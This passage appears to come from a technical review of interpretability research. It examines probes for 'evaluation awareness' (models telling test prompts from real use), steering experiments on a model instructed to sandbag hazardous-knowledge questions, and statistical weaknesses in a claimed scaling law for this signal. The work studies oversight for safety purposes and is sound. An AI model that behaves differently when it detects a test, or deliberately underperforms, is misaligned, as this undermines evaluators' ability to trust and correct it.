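Other studies have found information inside large models without tracing how the models use it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked inside Llama 3.3 70B for a difference between prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use. A model that can tell them apart might behave well only during tests.

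The researchers trained linear probes on six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers. The highest AUROC was 0.829, but they trained and scored that probe on the same benchmark. A probe trained on simple synthetic questions about being tested reached 0.816 on the benchmark, at layer 23. A random direction scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584. Even the 0.816 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used the benchmark to choose the best layer for each dataset.

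Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They told it to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probes restored less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt restored 83 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model probably does not rely on this signal when it underperforms on request.

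Steering with sparse autoencoder features looked more promising, since it restored up to 25 per cent. But accuracy of 15.6 per cent is worse than guessing, which would give 25 per cent if each question has four options. Any disturbance that made the model guess instead of avoiding the right answer would restore

(25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) = 22 per cent

of the lost accuracy. One feature for Japanese emoticons restored about that much. The result is therefore weak evidence that the features for testing or deception had any specific effect, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that steering may only have added noise. They tested no smaller Llama models, though *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) later applied their probing method to several sizes.

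The features came from a dictionary that Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire released it with one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Both layers are about 60 per cent of the way through their models, so the dictionaries would suit a comparison of features across sizes. Goodfire instead tested how well the features could steer each model, for example into talking like a pirate. On average, 121 features were active at once in the larger model and 91 in the smaller, but this difference may reflect how Goodfire trained the dictionaries, and the models also belong to different Llama releases.

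Later in 2025, Goodfire released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes both dictionaries, one for general reasoning and the other for mathematics. Some of their features are for backtracking, in which the model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another.

Steering R1 worked differently from steering the models Goodfire had studied before. It failed at the start of the model's reasoning and worked only after an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95 per cent of R1's reasoning in English begins with "Okay,", so the company suspects that the model treats the phrase as part of the prompt. When Goodfire amplified some features too strongly, R1 also returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire speculates that R1 detects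 its own confusion and corrects it.

If either effect occurs in reasoning models generally, steering results from ordinary small models may not apply to them. But Goodfire presents these as early observations and did not systematically study how often they occur. It also did not trace circuits or compare R1 with a smaller version. The smaller models released under R1's name would not form a proper size series with it, because DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs.

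Goodfire has since applied a sparse autoencoder to Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The original Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to AIwire's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025). Goodfire's undated post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports training the autoencoder on one layer and using its features to steer the model in the middle of its reasoning. This shows that dictionary methods can work on a trillion-parameter model. However, the post is mainly about engineering and does not measure how reliable the steering is, compare the results with smaller models or identify any circuits.

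### What these studies cost

The first obstacle is memory. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes and one with 405 billion needs about 810. Nguyen and colleagues fitted Llama 3.3 70B on a single H200 graphics processor and ran all their experiments in about 40 hours of processor time, which many academic groups can afford. A mixture-of-experts model runs faster because it uses only some of its parameters at a time, but it normally needs all of them in memory.

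Researchers without enough hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US service that runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. Prakash and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama on two of their own processors but used NDIF for the 405-billion-parameter one. They ran the larger model at 8 bits per parameter, which halves the memory needed but can slightly alter the activations. Even with remote access, they had to leave out their most detailed tests.

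*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, for groups with several processors. The method splits a model between them and records or steers its activations while it generates text. The paper demonstrates this on models with up to 70 billion parameters. It overstates the difficulty when it says that such work on large models is otherwise "effectively not possible", since Lieberum and colleagues did such work on Chinchilla in 2023. However, they worked at Google DeepMind, and colleagues there adapted the company's systems for them.

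Training a dictionary takes more computation than running a model a few thousand times. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire collected activations on 3 billion tokens, about half as much text as the English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken about a year. The company modified software for serving models to customers and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight processors. Ten such machines could finish in six hours.

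The activations from just one layer took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Circuit tracing needs a transcoder for every layer, so with around 60 layers the same amount of text would produce about 2 petabytes. This is one reason researchers have trained dictionaries on much larger models than they have traced circuits in.

Companies can also do this work on their own closed models. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. This showed that the method could handle a frontier model of its day. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so the result can't be placed on a size series, and outsiders can't access the activations they would need to check it.

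### Four different ceilings

Outsiders can study larger models for some purposes than for others. For each purpose, the table gives the largest model that published work appears to have covered by October 2026.

| Ceiling | Model | Parameters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest open-weight model | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | July 2026 |
| Largest dense member of an open family | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | July 2024 |
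| Largest model with public feature dictionaries | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 2025 |
| Largest open model with published feature circuits | Qwen3 14B | 14 billion | 2026 |

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that it would become the largest known open-weight model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, discussed its licence and noted that seven providers were already offering it. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly four times as many active parameters, based on the count for Kimi K3 in Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, so which model extends a size series further depends on whether researchers count total or active parameters.

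If Goodfire released its dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, the third ceiling would rise to a trillion parameters, but the company's post mentions no release. Few independent researchers can run even DeepSeek R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, as its model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, explains. People can use these to see what a feature responds to, but they would still need the model itself to test what the feature does.

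The fourth ceiling, for feature circuits in open models, is by far the lowest. It is set by Qwen3 14B, which is one two-hundredth of Kimi K3's total size. Anthropic has published feature circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is probably larger than Qwen3 14B, but its size is undisclosed. McDougall and colleagues' transcoders for Gemma 3 27B could nearly double the ceiling for open models. Prakash and colleagues traced an algorithm in a model almost 30 times larger than Qwen3 14B, but by testing a specific theory about marks and lookbacks. Feature circuits can reveal steps that nobody thought to look for, and that kind of evidence is still missing for the largest open models.

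## Does evaluation awareness follow a scaling law?

Evaluation awareness rises with size in some model families, but no single law fits all the open models tested. Evaluation awareness here means information inside a model that separates test prompts from ordinary use, like the signal that Nguyen and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B. In September 2025 another group claimed that this signal grows with model size as a power law, which could be used to forecast the signal in larger models. If the claim is right, developers learn less from a safety test of a larger model than from one of a smaller model. Other researchers have since applied the same probe to dozens of models, so the claim can now be checked.

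### How the probe works

Nguyen and colleagues built the probe from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter for "Yes" and once by the letter for "No". The later studies use 203 of these pairs. At every layer, researchers average the activations at the answer letter over all the "Yes" copies (m_test) and all the "No" copies (m_deploy). The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

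v = (m_test − m_deploy) / ‖m_test − m_deploy‖.

To score a new prompt of T tokens, they measure how far the activations aᵢ at each token point along v, and take the average:

s = (1/T) Σᵢ aᵢ · v.

The test set is 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use. The AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Researchers usually report only the best layer, which somewhat inflates the result.

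Both copies of every question are about being tested, so the direction captures the difference between admitting to being tested and denying it. It may not separate real test prompts from, say, a request for a lecture on project planning. A low AUROC may mean that the direction did not generalize to the new prompts, even though the model contains the information.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that gap can be. On Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe reached an AUROC of 0.707, while a probe trained directly on some of the dataset's prompts reached 0.996 on the others. Much of that near-perfect score may come from differences in topic and style, but it leaves little room for a larger model to hold more of the information. A trend in the standard probe's scores across model sizes could instead reflect how well its direction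 transfers.

### The claimed power law

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the signal as the distance d between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5. A power law for a model with N parameters would be

d = cNᵇ,

so that every tenfold increase in size multiplies d by the same factor, 10ᵇ. They say that the law allows researchers to forecast deceptive behaviour in future, larger models.

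A forecast needs values for c and b, and the paper gives neither. Its main figure has a smoothed trend line, which shows that the points tend to rise but provides no equation for extrapolating.

The main fit also appears to contain ten models, not 15: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. The other five are presumably Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers tested but left out. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and at least three are needed to tell whether a trend bends. The largest Gemma 3 model, at 27B, is an outlier. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that safety training may have suppressed its signal, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this.

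In Qwen2.5 the signal did not grow with size, and the smaller models had unusually strong signals. The researchers excluded the family because earlier work had found that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. The abstract of their forum post about the study, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, names Qwen and Llama as the two families they set out to examine. They published the Qwen results in an appendix, but excluding a family partly because it behaves differently makes the remaining families look more predictable than open models in general.

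The choice of d matters too, because it treats an AUROC of 0.22 as equal to one of 0.78. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), a later paper by the study's lead researcher and a colleague, reports results layer by layer. In Phi-3 Medium, the highest AUROC is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.22, so d would take its value from a layer where the probe ranks ordinary prompts above test prompts. The two kinds of prompt are still separable there, but the direction that stands for "Yes, I am being tested" points away from actual tests, so the separation is hard to interpret as awareness.

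A model's measured evaluation awareness can also depend on the chat template, the markup that shows where a user's message begins and ends. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three different templates, its AUROC varied substantially.

### Families that do not fit

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the probe to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek also asked each model whether each of the 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment. Guessing would be right half the time.

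| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
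| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

In Qwen2.5, the signal rises, drops and partly recovers, ending close to where it started after a 64-fold increase in size. In Gemma 2, it falls with each increase in size. The strongest signal is in a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and it exceeds the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues got from a Llama 70 times larger with the same kind of question.

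These series do not isolate size either, because distillation and depth do not change in step with it. Such differences would be a serious problem for measuring the effect of size alone, but they are less of an excuse for a law that is supposed to hold across families despite them.

Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts. A model that had memorised a prompt should be able to complete it almost word for word from the first 60 per cent. The completions scored only 0.114 to 0.158 on a measure of overlap with the real endings, and Qwen did not stand out from the other families. The test prompts were also harder for all 11 models to predict than similar prompts from the same dataset. The models' training data may still have included plenty of general discussion of AI testing, but the results don't support the specific reason for leaving Qwen out.

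However, Manek tested none of the models in the original main fit and used the highest AUROC instead of the distance from 0.5. The results contradict a universal law but do not show that the original measurements were wrong.

### Does the signal move to earlier layers?

Manek's more surprising finding is that, in both Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer is near the end of some of the smaller models but much earlier in the largest. Manek tentatively suggests that small models pick up surface cues that only become separable after a lot of processing, while larger models represent the context of a prompt more abstractly and from the start.

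In the largest Qwen models, the probe seems to detect individual words rather than an abstract representation of being tested. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is the first layer, if the reported layer numbers are exact. By Manek's description, the probe reads the activations before that layer's attention heads have moved any information between tokens. The activations at the answer letter can then represent only the letter itself, and the probe's direction can only be the difference between "A" and "B". An AUROC of 0.754 would then mean that this difference happens to align with words that are more common in one group of prompts.

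The best layer also varies between studies. Nayan and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on 35 models and found that the best layer of Gemma 2 9B was near the beginning, at layer 4, whereas Manek found it near the end. Nayan and colleagues also tested Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode on and off. The best layer was 6 in one case and 33 in the other, although the parameters were identical and the AUROC hardly changed (0.696 and 0.684). When distant layers score almost equally well, small changes in the procedure can change which one ranks first. The shift from late to early layers could be real, but confirming it would require comparing scores across all layers, not just the best layers.

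### The same probe on Gemma 3

The 35 models include several from the original study, so they allow a more direct check. Nayan and colleagues used part of the same dataset and also report the highest AUROC. In the table, "chat" means instruction-tuned.

| Series | Sizes | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 chat | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 base | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.761, 0.772, 0.696 |
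| Gemma 2 chat | 2B, 9B | 0.687, 0.707 |
| Qwen2 chat | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 chat | 1B, 3B | 0.860, 0.696 |

Scores for the Gemma 3 chat models do rise with size. Singh and Chaudhary found nearly the same pattern, with scores of 0.61, 0.75 and 0.79, and the two groups agree on the best layer for the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models. This part of the original claim has held up in an independent test. The Llama 3.2 figures also closely match Manek's. For Gemma 2, the two studies disagree even about the direction of the trend, since Manek found a clear fall between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

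The base versions of Gemma 3 show no such rise. Instruction tuning lowered the score at 1 billion parameters and raised it at 12 billion, so the trend depends on Google's post-training as well as on size. Chaudhary and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, to keep the chat templates consistent, so they could not have seen this difference.

Even where the signal rises, a power law cannot hold for long, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and d therefore cannot exceed 0.5. A power law drawn through the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models reaches that limit at just under 50 billion parameters using Singh and Chaudhary's values, and at a little over 100 billion using Nayan and colleagues' values. Beyond those sizes it gives impossible values of d, and Gemma 3 27B, which is well below both sizes, already departs from the trend.

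Prompt format may explain part of the rise. Evaluation prompts often look like exam questions while ordinary requests look like conversation, so a probe can separate them without detecting their purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) partially controls for this by using both benchmark-style and casual prompts for evaluation and for ordinary use. With this control, standard probes responded mostly to format. Nayan and colleagues note that Devbunova could recover a real signal of context by training the probe on pairs designed to separate context from format.

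On Devbunova's prompts, the standard probe scored 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728 for the Gemma 3 chat models, without the steady rise from 1 to 12 billion parameters seen on the original prompts. The probe could still separate the contexts better than chance, so format does not account for the whole signal. But it may account for the part that grew with model size on the original prompts.

### Recognising a test when asked

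Size has a modest effect on how well models identify evaluations when asked directly. Nayan and colleagues showed 500 conversations to 37 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and asked whether each conversation came from an evaluation. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators in earlier research.

AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, or roughly 0.13 over the whole range of sizes. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 at the same model size, with the largest gain in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen3's reasoning mode made almost no difference. A developer's training choices can therefore matter as much as making the model 64 times larger.

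Much of this ability also depends on prompt format. When formats were controlled, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified nearly every benchmark-style prompt as an evaluation, even when the prompt came from ordinary use. The best score with controlled formats was 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models.

The cues that models mention seem to change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to explain their decisions, and had a larger model sort the explanations. Gemma 3 1B mentioned formatting or artificial-looking details in 96 per cent of cases. Gemma 3 12B did so in 66 per cent, and in another 32.5 per cent it named a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so they also estimated how much each input token contributed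 in the two Phi-3 models. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total estimated contribution in Phi-3 Mini and 45 per cent in Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with larger models relying less on a few markers and more on the whole prompt, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

Training also affects the internal signal of evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a different probe, built from 16 pairs of prompts that tell the model it is talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of their six models, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters. In two Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, the signal was present after pre-training, grew clearly with supervised fine-tuning and then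 stayed about the same. Heidari and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2025 scaling result as a reason to expect evaluation awareness to persist.

### From a signal to deceptive behaviour

To forecast deception, researchers would also need to know how the signal affects what a model does. In the models tested so far, the signal is only weakly linked to behaviour. Across Nayan and colleagues' models, the strength of the internal signal was essentially unrelated to how well a model could spot a test when asked (a rank correlation of −0.11). Llama 3.2 1B, which has the strongest signal in Manek's table, did no better than guessing. Heidari and colleagues found that at most about 6 per cent of a model's answers contained even a weak hint that it suspected a test, and the probe could barely predict which answers those were.

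Steering provides better evidence that the signal can affect behavior. Nayan and colleagues saw little effect from steering one layer at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues had, but steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering with random directions had no such effect.

The model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and less safe when steered towards "evaluation", the opposite of safety researchers' concern that a model will behave better when it detects a test. Even an exact scaling law for the strength of the signal would not have predicted the direction of this effect.

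## How much can a handful of sizes prove?

Three to eight models can reveal a strong and regular effect of size, but they can seldom show how strong it is, which curve it follows or what a much larger model would score. Manek's published evaluation-awareness scores are useful for testing this because they cover six sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Each score is the probe's highest AUROC at any layer.

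### When every model is in order

The simplest sign of a trend is that the scores rise, or fall, with every increase in size. If size has no effect, the scores of n models are equally likely to come in any of n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Two of these orders are perfect trends, one rising and one falling, so a perfect trend would occur by chance with probability 2/n!.

| Number of sizes | Chance of perfect order | Chance of perfect order with at most one neighbouring pair swapped |
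|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3 | certain |
| 4 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 12 |
| 6 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 60 |
| 8 | 1 in 20,160 | 1 in 2,520 |

Scores that rise with size across only three models are weak evidence. The three smallest Qwen2.5 models score 0.711, 0.791 and 0.792, in order of size. A straight line fitted to those scores predicts 0.84 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scores 0.690.

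Researchers are more likely to report a chance trend when they look at several measurements and pick out the tidy ones. With five unrelated measurements on three models, the chance that at least one shows a perfect trend, rising or falling at every step up in size, is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent. The evidence on evaluation awareness looks much like what chance would produce. Manek's Gemma 2 scores fall at every step. Nayan and colleagues tested three series with three sizes each, and only the chat versions of Gemma 3 showed a perfect trend, which was upward. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.3 perfect trends in four such series, and these four contain two, in opposite directions.

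A result that rises or falls with every increase in model size is much harder to explain by chance across five or six sizes than across fewer. But other differences between the models, such as the amount of training, could still explain the pattern.

### Fitting a line

Order also ignores how much the scores change. To measure that, researchers usually plot each score y against the logarithm of size, x = log₁₀ N, so that every tenfold increase covers the same distance. They then fit the least-squares line ŷ = a + bx, which has the smallest possible sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope and height are

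b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² and a = ȳ − b x̄,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the models. For a new model at x₀, the prediction interval is

ŷ₀ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Each part of this formula stands for a different source of uncertainty:

- s is the typical distance between the models and the line. It is the square root of the sum of squared distances divided by n − 2, because fitting a line uses up two of the n observations.
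- t allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate from a few models. For a 95 per cent interval it is 12.7 with three models, 4.3 with four and 2.8 with six, and it approaches 1.96 with very many.
- The 1 under the root stands for the scatter of the new model itself, which would remain even if researchers knew the line exactly.
- 1/n stands for uncertainty about the height of the line.
- The last term stands for uncertainty about the slope. It grows with the square of the distance between the new model and the average size in the series.

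The table shows what the formula gives for a model with a trillion parameters.

| | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 6 | 3 |
| Slope per tenfold increase in size | −0.008 | −0.150 |
| Typical distance from the line (s) | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Multiplier (t) | 2.78 | 12.7 |
| Square root | 1.93 | 2.87 |
| Predicted AUROC at a trillion parameters | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 95 per cent prediction interval | 0.48 to 0.98 | 0.28 to 0.42 |

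The line for the six Qwen2.5 models is almost flat, and the interval for a trillion-parameter model runs from just below guessing to nearly perfect, which is too wide to support a useful prediction. Even the direction of the trend is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from a fall of 0.095 to a rise of 0.080 per tenfold increase in size. The interval is still wide, from 0.56 to 0.91, for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is about twice the size of the largest in the series.

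### A nearly perfect line to an absurd prediction

Gemma 2 looks far more convincing. Its three scores lie within 0.002 of a straight line, so the interval is much narrower than for Qwen2.5 despite there being fewer models. The result is also statistically significant, because three unrelated scores would form a line this straight only about 1 per cent of the time.

Yet the prediction makes no sense. The score is the highest AUROC from any layer, so a score of 0.35 would mean the probe did worse than guessing at every layer of the model. The line crosses 0.5, the score for guessing, at about 100 billion parameters, and the signal can hardly keep falling after that.

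The close fit is also largely luck, and the interval is narrow because s happens to be tiny. Manek calculated each AUROC from 400 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about 0.03 by the standard formula. The models all received the same prompts, so they share some of this error, but not nearly enough to explain agreement to within 0.002.

Other curves fit about as well as the data allow. Suppose that the distance from 0.5 shrinks as a power law:

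AUROC = 0.5 + 0.36 N^(−0.41),

with N in billions of parameters. This curve misses the three scores by at most 0.016, which is well within the sampling error, and predicts 0.52 at a trillion parameters. The straight line predicts 0.35. Three models cannot settle which curve is right, and the prediction interval does not cover this uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the chosen curve is the right one.

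Researchers usually handle bounded scores by fitting a line to the log-odds, ln(A / (1 − A)), where A is the AUROC. This keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. Without it, the interval predicted for Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model from the three smaller ones would run from 0.30 to an impossible 1.39. But the log-odds line still predicts 0.32 for Gemma 2, because nothing in the formula makes the curve level off at 0.5. Researchers have to add that limit themselves, using what they know about the measurement.

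### What a correlation from six models means

Small numbers weaken correlations too, including those that Tigges and colleagues found between circuit size and model size in six Pythia models. To test a correlation r, statisticians convert it to

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With six models, t has to exceed 2.78 for significance at the 5 per cent level, and r therefore has to exceed 0.81.

| Task | Correlation | Chance of one at least this strong if size has no effect | 95 per cent interval |
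|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, and subject-verb agreement | 0.72 each | 11 per cent | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.9 | 1.5 per cent | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 0.6 | 21 per cent | −0.41 to 0.95 |

Only the correlation of 0.9 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The usual correction for testing four tasks divides that threshold by four, and the correlation then just misses it. All four correlations are positive, which adds some support, but less than four separate studies would, because they all come from the same six models.

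The intervals also show that a correlation that fails a significance test is only weak evidence against a relationship. With six models, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with no relationship and with an almost perfect one. Larger models may well have larger circuits, but these correlations are not enough to establish that.

A further weakness is that Tigges and colleagues averaged the circuit sizes over every saved version of each model, including early ones that could not yet do the task. They acknowledge that circuits from that stage generally mean little. The 70-million-parameter model never learns the John-and-Mary task, so its circuit for that task is hard to interpret even at the end of training. If the researchers correlated parameter counts rather than their logarithms, the 2.8-billion-parameter model accounts for over 60 per cent of the variation in model size, so one unusual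 circuit there could create or hide a correlation.

### One training run per size

Developers normally release one training run per size. Another run with a different random seed would start from different parameters and usually use the training text in a different order, so it could score differently. With only one run per size, researchers cannot tell whether a difference in scores between sizes comes from size or from the seed.

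In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much results vary by chance by training nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, which range from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this gave ten runs at each size. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, and larger models did better on the tests that were not too hard for models this small. Linear probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech also gave similar results across runs.

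Individual answers were less stable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.5 between runs that differed only in their seed. Two runs can therefore get similar scores while answering many questions differently. This variation may affect a trend in one particular behaviour even when it doesn't affect a trend in average accuracy.

Two of the 50 runs also went wrong, with sudden spikes in prediction error and lasting damage to performance. If the same proportion held elsewhere, a series of six models, each trained once, would include at least one bad run about 22 per cent of the time. Both failures were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the largest size tested, so the risk for bigger models could be higher, though developers would probably notice a run this bad and restart it. A milder problem might go unnoticed, and could explain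 something like the unusual middle layers of Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Van der Wal and colleagues are more optimistic about predictions across sizes. They found that measures of the models' representations changed over training in almost the same way at every size, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. This is encouraging, but nearly any two quantities that change quickly early in training and then settle will correlate strongly. They did not compare circuits between runs, which would be the most useful test for claims about mechanisms. Almost no repeated training runs are available for large models. They mention a group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds but has not released them.

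Seeds matter most when a model either learns something or fails to. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, with 200 models at each of several sizes that differed only in their seed. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those seen in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one for models that had learned a general method and one for those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high, as did the scores in many series with one run per size.

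Suppose the chance of learning a mechanism rises gradually across four successive model sizes, from 10 to 30, 60 and 90 per cent. A researcher with one run at each size will see a single clean jump from absence to presence 71 per cent of the time, and luck will determine whether it appears at the second, third or fourth size. In another 25 per cent of cases, a larger model will lack the mechanism when a smaller one has it, even though the underlying probability never falls.

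Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models, though in a less natural experiment. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times, and some of the models relearned how to answer with a letter while others scored close to zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter model relearned it every time. Training a model from scratch might produce less variation or more, but nobody has run that experiment at this size with so many seeds.

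The results are also consistent with real thresholds. In the addition experiment, no model with fewer than three layers learned the general method with any seed, though most single runs would suggest a threshold at a larger size. The absence of planning features in Qwen3 1.7B could likewise reflect that particular run, and there is no way to check because Alibaba released only one run per size.

### Choices that can create a trend

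Researchers make many decisions between measuring a model and plotting a point, and some of these can produce a trend or make one look stronger.

Choosing the best layer is the most common in probing studies. For a probe that detects nothing, the AUROC on 200 test prompts and 200 ordinary ones varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((200 + 200 + 1) / (12 × 200 × 200)) = 0.029.

The best of 24 independent probes of this kind will score about 0.56 on average, and the best of 64 about 0.57. Larger models usually have more layers, so choosing the best layer alone gives them a slight advantage. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces this advantage, but real probe directions can pick up irrelevant differences in topic or style, which makes misleadingly high scores more common than the formula implies. Choosing the layer on half of the prompts and reporting its score on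 the other half would remove the part of the advantage that comes from the sample of prompts.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* combined this choice with three others: measuring only the distance from 0.5, pooling families, and leaving out Qwen2.5. Measuring only the distance makes any chance variation look like signal. Each decision may be defensible, but together they make a rising trend easier to find.

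Pooling models from different families can create a trend that exists in none of them. If one family has only small models that all score 0.65 and another has only large models that all score 0.75, a line through all the models will rise even though size has no effect within either family. In Manek's data, a line through all 11 models falls by 0.07 per tenfold increase in size. That is about nine times as steep as the line for Qwen2.5 and half as steep as the one for Gemma 2, so it describes neither family. Fitting a separate line for each family avoids the problem but leaves very few models per line.

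In a short series, dropping even one model can change the result. Removing the smallest Qwen2.5 model changes the slope from −0.008 to −0.049. There may be a good reason to leave a model out, such as a known fault in its training. But if it is left out mainly because it lies far from the line, the remaining points will fit better and the prediction interval will be too narrow. Reporting the fit both with and without the model shows readers how much the result depends on it.

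A less obvious mistake is to treat many prompts as if they were many models. Six models tested on 400 prompts produce 2,400 scores, and a statistical program that receives all of them as separate observations will report a very precise trend. The variance of one model's score around the line has two parts,

σ²_model + σ²_prompt / m,

where m is the number of prompts. More prompts shrink only the second part. In Qwen2.5 the scatter around the line is 0.047, and sampling of prompts accounts for at most 0.025 of this. Since variances add and standard deviations do not, that leaves about 0.040 from differences between the models themselves. With unlimited prompts, the prediction interval at a trillion parameters would therefore narrow only from ±0.25 to about ±0.21. The same goes for saved versions of one model from different points in training. They show how that run developed, but they are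 not a sample of independent models.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Right-or-wrong scoring can make gradual growth look sudden, as with the choice of "an" in Qwen3. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out the effect mathematically. They assumed that a model's prediction error per token falls smoothly with size N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

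p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

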